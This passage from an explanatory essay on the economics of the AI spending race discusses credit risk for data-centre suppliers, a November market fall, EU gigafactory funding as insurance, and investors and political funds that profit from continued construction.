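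These troubles can spread to AI developers. In its amended filing, Anthropic added a warning that some of its suppliers depend on other parties' credit, and that capacity it has ordered could arrive late, cost more or never arrive. A developer that signed contracts early to beat its rivals could then be left with reservations for data centres that nobody can afford to build.

The evidence that investors lowered their forecasts for the whole economy is much weaker. A general loss of faith in growth should have hurt most companies, but the Dow Jones index rose 3% on 4 November, and four of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose during the next day's crash. As with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, the differences between companies are more informative than the size of the fall. They suggest that the causes were limits on construction, expensive credit and doubts about profits. Fewer data centres would delay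 some of AI's benefits, so growth expectations may still have fallen a little.

### Governments that fear falling behind

Governments can enter a spending contest too. The European Union has few frontier developers of its own, and its leaders often describe it as late to the AI race. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, rejected the idea that Europe had already lost, saying the race was far from over. She announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for four "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. Two months later, the Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) included up to five.

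A government that fears falling behind may aim for a certain share of the world's computing capacity, which makes its spending depend on everyone else's. Suppose Europe had 5% of the total and wanted 15%. It would have to multiply its capacity by about 3.4 if the rest of the world stopped building, and by about 6.7 if everyone else doubled theirs. A target based on what European hospitals and factories need wouldn't rise just because other countries built more.

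The €20 billion planned for European gigafactories is very little for an attempt to win the frontier race, since Meta alone spent about $35 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The plan makes more sense as insurance, because European companies and researchers would still have somewhere to run AI if the United States restricted access or raised prices. Fear of falling behind makes the most visible project the easiest to fund, but a government that mainly wants adoption should compare gigafactories with cheaper options, such as training workers or helping companies use existing models.

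### Investors in the race

If companies and governments are going to spend enormous sums to beat each other, an investor can profit without knowing who will win. The obvious way is to invest in the suppliers, which receive 80 of the 100 in the contest with five companies.

In his 2024 essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy to beat China. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The publication Transformer put its size at more than $1.5 billion in spring 2026. These investments can pay off even if superintelligence never arrives, as long as other people believe in the race strongly enough to keep building.

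The same investments could lose value if that belief weakens. Shares in chipmakers, power companies and data centre operators were among those that fell most in November, so a fund that still held such shares and hadn't hedged against a fall would have lost heavily.

Other investors have tried to keep the spending going through politics. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to back candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that it thinks would help China gain "global AI superiority". Its donors may believe this, and many would also lose money if construction stopped. In November's local votes on data centres, most voters were deciding about electricity, water and land near their homes, and they voted against construction despite the race with China.
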